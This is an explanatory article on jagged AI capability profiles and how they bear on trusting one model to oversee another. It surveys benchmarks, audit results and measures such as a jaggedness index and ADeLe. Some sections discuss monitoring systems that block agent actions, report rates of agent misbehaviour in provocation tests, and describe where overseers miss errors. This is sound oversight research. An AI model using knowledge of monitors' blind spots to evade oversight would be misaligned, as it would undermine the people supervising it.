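# Jagged capability profiles and when to trust a model with oversight

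## What is a jagged capability profile, and what does overseeing another model involve?

Researchers call an AI model jagged when it does far better at some tasks than at others, in a pattern that people do not share. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solves 97.6% of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart; the previous best bound was 240. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) reports its results on 522 questions about pictures and video clips that need no special knowledge, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone in a clip stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while Astra answered 53.6% correctly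 at its highest reasoning setting.

This unevenness becomes a problem when one model checks another's work. A person choosing a model for that job will naturally look at what it does best, but its best results may be a poor guide to how well it will do the checks required. A capability profile is meant to help with the choice by giving a separate ability estimate for each domain or kind of demand, instead of a single score.

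Examples of models failing easy tasks go out of date quickly, so each one needs a date. OpenAI has already followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model score on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, compared with 89.1% for people. Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the organisation's standard software, while OpenAI reports 99.9% with its own. Anyone calling visual puzzles a weakness of Astra would therefore have to specify which puzzles and which tools. Tools helped less on the everyday pictures. When Guo and colleagues let Astra work through part of that test inside OpenAI's coding agent, it scored 59.3%.

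Jaggedness also has to be measured against a baseline. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the average person, or the average expert for professional skills. They compare a model with a population because no individual is equally good at everything. By their definition, a model is smooth if it is better or worse than people by the same margin everywhere. They also propose an index that reduces the spread to one number. Other models can serve as the baseline too. An item, meaning one test question or task, may be hard for people but easy for nearly every model, and a model that fails it is then unusual compared with other models.

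### Two forms of unevenness

A model can be uneven across domains, such as being strong at mathematics but weak at reading a scene. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 34 visual capabilities. A few of Astra's scores are enough to form a small capability profile.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 |
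| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The human figure in each row comes from a separate benchmark and describes a different group of people, so the gaps are only roughly comparable across rows. Still, no reasonable correction would make the profile flat. An average of the five Astra scores would be nearly useless to a hospital that wanted help with slides.

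Profiles also differ between models, and a ranking by total score can hide the differences. On the everyday pictures of Guo and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trails Astra by nine points overall, but it scored 59% to Astra's 22% on questions about what a person or object in the scene could physically reach. There were only 27 such questions, but the gap is large and runs opposite to the overall ranking.

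Unevenness within a domain is harder to see. Here a model passes hard items and fails easier ones of the same kind, so even a separate score for the domain is misleading. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes how users encounter this, when a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. Models may also be better at some kinds of mathematics than others. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers considered this possibility in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). He found the results extraordinary but doubted that models were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced many more results. This argument weakens as results accumulate, and Gowers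 expected his account to become outdated. It is also more about kinds of problem than difficulty, so it is at most a hint that models fail easier problems while solving harder ones of the same kind.

Whether jaggedness falls between domains or within one depends on how finely the domains are drawn. Astra scored 86.0 on general medical image understanding, above the 81.5 of the best earlier model in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison. It scored 23.8 on microscopy and pathology, where the models often found the right cell nucleus but then failed to identify its type. A profile with a single entry for "medical images" would hide this gap, and splitting the entry in two would turn it into an ordinary difference between domains. This suggests that some within-domain jaggedness is a sign of badly chosen domains. However, no sensible list of domains would separate Gans's nearly identical prompts.

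### Where the idea comes from

The observation is much older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation while low-level perception took a great deal, so machines did well at things people find hard and badly at things people do without thinking. This claim about unevenness across domains became known as Moravec's paradox, and the scores for Astra above are broadly consistent with it.

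The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic consulting tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked with GPT-4, then the leading model, and others worked without AI. On 18 tasks that the researchers judged to be within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better work. The researchers also picked one task that looked comparable but was beyond the model's abilities, and on that task consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. The frontier is the line between tasks that are within the model's abilities and tasks that are beyond them. It is jagged because workers can't judge from how difficult a task looks which side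 it falls on.

The experiment included only one task chosen because GPT-4 would fail it, so it cannot show how common such tasks are. Although the experiment was designed to study productivity, it is also relevant to oversight because the consultants were free to reject GPT-4's output. They were in effect checking a model's work, and on that task many of them accepted its errors.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and Gans credits him with it. The term is now common. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains it to general readers as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 30 countries helped guide, also uses the term. It reports that leading systems still have trouble with some simple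 tasks. They may miscount the things shown in a picture, misjudge how objects are arranged in space, or fail to get back on track after a simple mistake during a long task. An overseer would often need these skills.

### What an overseer does

An overseer is a model that checks the work of another model, called the overseen model. When grading, the overseer decides whether an answer is right. When reviewing code, it looks for bugs or security holes in a proposed change to a program. When checking a proof, it looks for a step that does not follow from the earlier ones. When monitoring, it watches an agent, a model that carries out a long task by taking actions on a computer, and raises an alarm or stops the agent when something looks wrong.

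How much ability an overseer needs depends on the help it gets. Guo and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to grade every answer in their study, although it solved only 30.5% of the questions itself. It could grade them because people had written a reference answer and a list of required points for each question. The grader compared each answer with that text and never saw the picture. When the researchers substituted graders from two other companies, the verdicts agreed on more than 95% of answers. This is good evidence that the grading was consistent but weaker evidence that it was accurate, since graders with the same blind spot would also agree.

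Most oversight has no reference answer. When an agent writes a program, nobody has a correct version to compare it with, or there would be no reason to run the agent. People can check some of the work themselves, but they cannot read everything that fast models produce, and some of it, such as a long proof in a specialised field, is too difficult for most of the people who might be asked to approve it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. Many of these methods give part of the checking to another model. The human supervisor then has the smaller task of judging the overseer, and the oversight depends on doing that well.

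OpenAI already runs such a system around Astra. An automatic reviewer can deny an agent permission to act, and a set of classifiers (models that sort behaviour into permitted and suspect) checks the agent's reasoning and actions and stops whatever looks unauthorised. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, the reviewer cut the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. That is a reduction of about four fifths for the older model and a quarter for the newer one. Astra's rates are low enough that chance may explain part of the difference. It may also be that a better-behaved model's remaining mistakes are mostly hard to spot, in which case an overseer's record with one model would be a poor guide to its record with the next.

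### Misses and false alarms

An overseer can miss an error in the work it checks, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging correct work. Its catch rate is the share of errors it flags, its miss rate is the share of errors it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct work it flags. A catch rate is uninformative without the false-alarm rate, because an overseer that flagged everything would catch every error.

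Suppose 50 out of 1,000 pieces of work contain an error, and an overseer has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 45 of the 50 faulty pieces and 95 of the 950 sound ones. About two thirds of its alarms are therefore false, and whoever follows them up may soon stop taking them seriously. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its own checks, which sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

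Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors are calculation slips and 10 are misread diagrams, and that the overseer catches all of the slips and half of the misreadings. Its overall catch rate is still 90%, but the rate is only 50% for someone who sends it nothing but diagrams. The overall rate can hide a weakness like this in any overseer with an uneven profile, which is the main reason to want the profile with it.

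An overseer is presumably more likely to miss a mistake when it is weak in the same places as the model it oversees. There is some evidence that models share weaknesses. Guo and colleagues sorted several thousand failed answers by cause, and on questions that five or more models got wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. However, they studied models answering questions and did not test whether one model would notice another's mistake.

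### From hard tests to easier work

When a person passes a hard test, we can usually trust them with easier work. A school that hires someone with a doctorate in mathematics to mark arithmetic homework does not test their arithmetic first. This is sensible because people mostly learn the easy parts of a subject before the hard parts, and they tend to agree about which parts are easy and which are hard. Neither reason automatically applies to a model, whose training need not follow the order of a school curriculum.

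Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a model's best performance may overestimate its worst, and so trust it too much. They expect this hazard but do not measure it. Gans explains why averages mislead even careful users by describing a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long, sagging spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. This is a theoretical model, and real tasks may not fall evenly along the bridge, but it shows how a test that gives equal weight to strong and weak regions can understate the errors users meet. An accurate capability profile would help a supervisor avoid the weak regions, as a walker who knows where the long spans are can avoid them.

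A model can have a high total score and still do disappointing work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which lead its own capabilities index. This does not prove that models fail easy tasks after passing hard ones, because office work may not be easier than a benchmark. But it is evidence against inferring competence at a particular job from a total score. A doctorate is grounds for trusting a person, but trusting a model as an overseer requires direct evidence that it handles the easier items in the domain where it will work and notices errors there that it did not make.

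## Do models really fail easy problems while solving hard ones?

Models do fail easy problems while solving hard ones, but less often than raw test scores suggest. Some apparent failures come from errors in the answer key, and others are slips that the model would not repeat. A problem that is easy for people also may not be easy for a model. For oversight, it matters whether a failure is a slip or a stable weakness, because running the overseer again can correct a slip but won't help if the overseer misses the same kind of error every time.

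### The evidence from 2024

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM project. The newest dated from 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and text tasks such as shortening a schedule. The researchers graded difficulty from 0 to 100 using simple measures, such as the number of carries in a sum, and calibrated these measures against people's estimates of how often an average person would fail. They asked the models every question in 15 phrasings.

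Models generally did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But there was almost no range of easy questions on which the models made no errors. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the easier questions. Human checking did not solve the problem, because people let few errors through on easy additions and many anagrams, which are simple to check, but not on any difficulty range of the other tasks.

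The study left out models that reason at length before answering. Its press release, Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, reports that the same problems persisted in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives no figures. All of these models are now more than two years old.

Accuracy at each level of difficulty does not reveal whether a model that solves a hard problem can also solve the easier problem inside it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built 732 pairs of questions to find out. In each pair, the steps that the easy question requires are only some of those that the hard one requires. For example, the easy question gives two houses with three bedrooms each and asks for the number of bedrooms. The hard one adds that each bedroom has two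 windows and asks for the number of windows. The benchmark, ConsisEval, covers mathematics, code and following instructions. Its consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it has answered the hard one correctly:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ) P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

P(aᵢ) is the model's chance of answering the easy question in pair i correctly in a single attempt, and P(bᵢ) is its chance of doing so for the hard question. The researchers estimated both from repeated attempts. A pair counts for more when the model is likely to solve its hard question.

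GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, so when it could solve a hard question, it still failed the easier version about 8% of the time. Psychometricians call this a Guttman error. The model scored 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in following instructions and 88.1% in code. In mathematics, it was barely more likely to solve an easy question when it could solve the hard version (96.8%) than it was overall (96.2%). Yang and colleagues assume that people would score 100% apart from carelessness, but they did not test any people. Stronger models mostly had higher scores, which suggests that these failures become rarer as models improve.

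### Newer models

Nearly all models fail some problems that most people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested 39 model configurations on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players list words that they can make from seven letters. Between 83% and 91% of human players found the words "data", "loll" and "acai", but 94% to 98% of the configurations missed them. The models never used a forbidden letter in their final lists, so they had trouble thinking of the words rather than applying the rule. They may be better at checking such a list than at writing one, though the study did not test this. The models were small or inexpensive ones from 2025, and the human players could use hints.

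A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came much closer to the human order of difficulty on Dutch word puzzles in which three clues point to a single word. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles. Sol scored 72.5% on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, 90.4% on those that one person solved, 93.4% on those that two solved, and 95.3% on the 57 that all three solved. It did better than these people overall, but its accuracy rose with the number of people who solved a puzzle. Its performance was still somewhat jagged, because it failed about one attempt in twenty on the easiest puzzles while solving most of those that everyone missed.

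Irrelevant information can make a model fail a problem it would otherwise solve. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to 60 graduate economics problems and gave both versions to 38 models. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. Each model had rated the difficulty of the original problems. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the quarter of cases models rated easiest and by 6.1 points in the quarter they rated hardest.

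Part of that difference arises because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solves, and such problems made up 42% of the hardest quarter but only 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model solved less than half the time, the trend shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The passage clearly lowers accuracy, but it is less certain that it does so more on problems that look easy. A model's rating of a problem as easy is still no reason for supervisors to skip checking its answer.

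Models can also fail everyday questions. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with a hidden trap of this sort, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. The researchers selected requests that made a strong model fail, so this figure does not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

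One model can beat another on hard programming tasks and still fail more of the easier ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested coding systems on 642 tasks from real software projects and labelled 51 of them Hard. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard ones and Gemini solved 30. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 45 of the Hard tasks, but the published percentages imply that it failed about 38 of the easier ones, compared with about 12 for Gemini. Someone who chose between Sonnet and Gemini by their results on the Hard tasks would pick the model that failed about three times as many easier tasks.

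These comparisons have weaknesses. A task qualified as Hard if at least two of five model families failed it, so any system whose failures helped select the tasks will look worse on them. The systems also ran in different software, and Gemini reached the 50-minute time limit in 78 runs.

### Faulty questions and answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as a failure. As models improve, these false failures make up a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 easy items in a test have wrong keys, and that a model really answers 99% of the items correctly. It will appear to fail about 30 items, and about two thirds of those will be correct answers marked wrong.

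Physics benchmarks turned out to be much worse than that. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six of them. The physicists attributed only 19 of 308 recorded errors to the model. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, sometimes because the model wrote the same formula in another form. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, although the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the auditors kept. These are hard questions, so the audit is little evidence of how often models fail easy ones, but it does show that scores can be badly wrong even on a widely used benchmark.

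Repeated failure is not enough to establish that a model has a weakness. The auditors looked at 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that Sol had failed on every attempt, and found that the model was wrong on only eight. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong every time. Failure by several models on the same task is no better as evidence. Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped 480 of the 731 tasks in the earlier version of their benchmark. Every system they tried had previously failed 18 of the 27 tasks in one group with repaired instructions.

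Whether a wrong answer key makes a model look jagged probably depends on how researchers decide that an item is easy. If they use people's actual answers, a wrong key will usually make the item look hard for people too, so a model's failure won't be surprising. If they use difficulty ratings or count the steps in a solution, the item will still look easy, and the model's failure will look like jaggedness.

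Some failures remain after careful audits. Van Noord and Voors rechecked 28 of Sol's answers that had been marked wrong under their answer key, and accepted only three. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics problem in which all four of Sol's attempts correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but each time Sol added their reciprocals, failing at the simplest step after getting the physics right.

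### Slips and stable gaps

Suppose two models each fail 10% of the easy items in a test. One has a 10% chance of failing any given easy item, while the other always fails the same 10%. You couldn't tell them apart from a single run, and both could get a consistency score of 90% on ConsisEval.

Running each item five times would tell the two models apart. The first model would fail a given item all five times only once in 100,000 cases, whereas the second would fail a tenth of the items every time. If both were overseers giving yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote over five runs would cut the first model's error rate to below 1% but leave the second's at 10%. The first model's figures assume that its slips in separate runs are independent.

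Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, an Anthropic study, measured the two kinds of error in real models. They split error into a systematic part, the bias, and a part that varies between attempts, the variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

They call the variance's share of the total "incoherence". It is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors are entirely random. In models from the summer of 2025, incoherence grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On easy tasks, however, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones. This suggests that when a large model fails an easy item, it is relatively likely to fail it again. That is an inference, since the researchers studied how models fail in general and did not compare hard items with easier ones.

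In the corrected physics results, Sol made four attempts at each of the 116 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that remained after an audit. The published scores imply 99 failed attempts. Forty of these were on ten questions that Sol never solved. The other 59, about 60% of the failures, were on questions that it solved at least once. Four attempts are too few to show that Sol can't solve the ten it never solved.

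A failure can also be consistent in one model and erratic in another. Akimitsu ran every problem five times. The irrelevant passage made models without a reasoning mode less accurate, but they gave the same answer slightly more often across runs. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent, so repeated runs would be more likely to expose the problem in them.

The available data on programming give only an upper limit on slips. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three software set-ups and found that 65% of the variation in results remained after they accounted for the task, the model and the software. They attribute this remainder to variation between runs, but it also includes any stable tendency of one model to fail particular tasks, which a jagged profile would produce.

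### Easy for people or easy for models?

A model can also look jagged because people's sense of difficulty does not apply to it. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) compared people with three models on 100 puzzles of five types, using response time as a sign of difficulty for people and reasoning length for models. Within each type, people and models mostly agreed about which puzzles were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest but required the least reasoning from every model, while mazes were fairly quick for people but the hardest type for models.

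Human difficulty therefore seems a reasonable measure of difficulty for models within a narrow domain, but a poor one across domains. The three models' results were closely correlated (pooled correlations of 0.76 to 0.88), so a model that finds mazes harder than arithmetic is unusual only by human standards. An overseer that fails an easy maze after solving harder ones is more worrying. However, the study is small, and time and reasoning length are only indirect signs of difficulty. One alternative is to rate items by the abilities they require, as the ADeLe scales do.

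Defining difficulty by human accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compares people with V-JEPA2, a video model, at predicting physical events. On clips that fewer than half of the people judged correctly, people scored 30.7% and the model scored 50.4%. The model was close to chance, so its higher score doesn't show that it is good at hard items. People scored below chance because the researchers had selected the clips that misled them.

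The physics example shows that stable failures on simple steps exist, and the Dutch puzzles suggest that they may be uncommon where a model is strong. Their rate is unknown because none of these studies combines an audit of easy items, repeated runs and a comparison of difficulty within a single domain for a current leading model.

### Possible causes

The most familiar explanation is that developers can train models best on tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about this kind of training, explains that a program can provide rewards easily and reliably when it can check the answer, but usually can't for open-ended helpfulness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. This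 explanation fits a model that excels at mathematics but struggles to read a scene. Neither book tests whether such rewards cause the unevenness.

The explanation also works less well within a domain. A program can check an easy sum at least as readily as a hard one, and it can check a Spelling Bee word instantly. Zhou and colleagues offer a conjecture that could apply here. Developers may be adding more difficult examples to the training data, and every extra correct answer raises a benchmark score, whether or not the model has mastered the easy problems.

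In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that some abilities leave too little trace in the data for models to learn them well. One is metacognition, which includes monitoring one's own work and noticing when it is going wrong. To illustrate this, they asked three leading models of late 2025 to build an app for practising three simple chess endgames. The models could write the software, but they often included impossible positions and did not check them with the chess library they had already loaded. A model with this weakness would be a poor overseer, however much it knew.

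Their broader evidence is a survey showing that large brain-imaging datasets concentrate on vision and language, which models handle well, and that the benchmarks AI companies publish rarely cover the abilities the theory says are missing. But models learned vision and language from pictures and text, not brain scans, so the overlap between brain-imaging data and model strengths may be a coincidence. The trap questions of Wu and colleagues also complicate the theory. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the obstacle directly, the models usually showed that they had the relevant knowledge. They had failed to apply it, and more data about everyday facts might not fix that.

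The best-controlled evidence comes from very small networks. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, invented a game in which the player sees numbers in five slots and must predict what kind of board comes next. The correct prediction depends on the total in the first slot and on a hidden switch. A high total turns the switch on, a low one turns it off, and anything between leaves it unchanged. Tsiokos knew every correct answer and could therefore measure exactly what the networks had learned.

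On average, the networks' predictions were almost perfect, but on some specially constructed sequences they were as far off as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. The networks had also learned the totals unevenly. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals, which the task did not require, only 5% to 10% of the time. When the networks misjudged a board, its first total was usually close to one of the cutoffs, where a small error changes the category.

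Tsiokos then passed better, separately learned totals to the part of the network that made predictions, which cut these misjudgements by a factor of 1.3 to 17. Some errors remained even with exact totals, so uneven learning of intermediate quantities explains only part of the failures. Tsiokos has not tested this explanation in large models, where researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires.

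## How is unevenness across domains measured?

To measure how uneven a model is, researchers first have to put its test scores on a common scale, because 75% may be an excellent result on one test and a poor one on another. Some compare the model with people on each test. Others rate how demanding each question is and find the level at which the model starts to fail.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, compare the model with people. For each task, they subtract the average human score (μ) from the model's score (x) and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores (σ), which measures how widely people differ:

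z = (x − μ) / σ

A model with a z-score of 2 is two standard deviations above the human average. On some tasks a model may be so far ahead of people that one score would swamp all the others, so the researchers clip z-scores at a limit, such as 3 in either direction. The clipped scores, z′, form the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation across the N tasks in the profile:

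J = √( Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² / N )

Here z̄′ is the model's average clipped score. J is 0 for a perfectly smooth model and can't exceed 3 when the clipping limit is 3.

The worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual pattern puzzles.

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
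|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, which gives 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did better on both tests but gained more in visual reasoning, so its profile is smoother. Morris and colleagues offer these numbers to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research.

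J does not depend on how good a model is overall. A model that only matched the average person on one task and scored three standard deviations lower on the other would also have a J of 1.50. Morris and colleagues also report the average z-score, which would distinguish that model from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither number shows which task is the weak one, so someone choosing an overseer would need the model's score on each task.

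J also depends on the choice of tasks. If we added a second mathematics contest on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well, its J would fall to 1.42 without any change in the model. The tests' ceilings also affect J. Full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that answered everything correctly would still have a J of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the ceiling in mathematics and far from it in visual reasoning, so almost any much better model would have had a lower J on these two tests.

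### Which people to compare with

The two human averages in the example come from different groups. The AIME average is for contestants, who are far better at mathematics than most adults, while the ARC-AGI-1 average is for people in general. Ordinary adults would presumably answer very few AIME questions correctly. If their average were used instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its J to 2.01.

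Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human baselines often come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowd workers. A claim that a model is above or below "human level" may then be true only relative to that group.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult in ten domains taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each domain is worth up to ten points, so a model that matches such an adult in all of them scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, four points in visual processing, and none in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn and retain new information.

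GPT-5's total score was twice GPT-4's, but its profile was slightly more uneven. The standard deviation of the ten domain scores was 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, which reduced its spread.

Each domain's score is capped at ten points, so a model that far surpasses well-educated adults at mathematics scores the same as one that only matches them. The profile therefore shows where a model falls short of that level but not how far it exceeds it. This matters little to a supervisor worried about weak spots, but an overseer that has to check expert work may need to do better than a well-educated adult.

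### How ADeLe builds a profile

Average scores can also mislead because a benchmark's name may not describe what it tests. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", starts from individual questions instead. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) used it to profile 15 models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*.

The method begins with 18 rubrics, one for each dimension of difficulty. Eleven dimensions are general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and identifying relevant information. Five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. GPT-4o uses each rubric to rate the question from level 0, meaning no demand, to level 5 or more. For example, suppose Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where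 Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level l, or about one in a hundred at level 3. For most areas of knowledge, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study.

The model being profiled then answers 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each dimension, the researchers plot the share of correct answers against the demand level. At each level, they include only questions that make no higher demand on any other dimension. For example, a level 3 question about natural science counts towards the natural science curve only if it requires no more than level 3 reasoning, attention and so on. Otherwise, a failure of reasoning could be mistaken for a gap in knowledge.

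Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve, the falling S-shape also used in item response theory. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should correctly answer about half the questions at that level, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones.

This kind of ability estimate is more stable than an average score. Llama answered 62% of the questions on its natural science curve correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40%, but wouldn't change its success rate at each difficulty level or its estimated ability of 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on how other models performed, so it won't change when a new model comes out.

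### What the profiles explain and predict

ADeLe can explain why one model does well on some "reasoning" tests and badly on others. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its ability was between 4.2 and 4.5 in each of three kinds of reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem requires at most level 2 in each kind, while the hard olympiad problems are mostly around level 4 and sometimes reach 5. The same model scored 61.8% on the easier OlymMATH problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA requires less reasoning than those problems but much more scientific knowledge.

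Zhou and colleagues analysed 20 benchmarks and found that each one missed some of the abilities it claimed to test, also tested others, or both. For example, success on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depends heavily on finding the right details in the text. A hospital that treated this score as a measure of calculation might blame a model's arithmetic when the model had failed to find those details.

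The researchers also tested whether demand levels could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a statistical predictor on the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the predictor by AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a question the model answered correctly a higher chance of success than one the model failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

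| Questions to predict | AUROC, averaged over the 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well as the predictor that used demand levels. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks its performance dropped much more than the other predictor's. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. The nearest figure in the paper is an AUROC of 0.882, for GPT-4o on familiar tasks.

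These results support the demand levels more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictors learned from each model's answers and did not use its 18 ability estimates. An AUROC of 0.75 also leaves many failures unexplained. Some of these may be the odd failures that make models seem jagged. For example, the Spelling Bee words that models missed in Tuck and Verma's study would presumably rate low on every demand scale.

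### Where ADeLe profiles can mislead

Because GPT-4o assigned the demand levels, its mistakes could distort every profile. Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones on 900 questions. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. But the five human raters were all co-authors, and some of the questions were beyond their expertise. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3, another language model, matched the human ones almost as well, so the method does not depend on GPT-4o.

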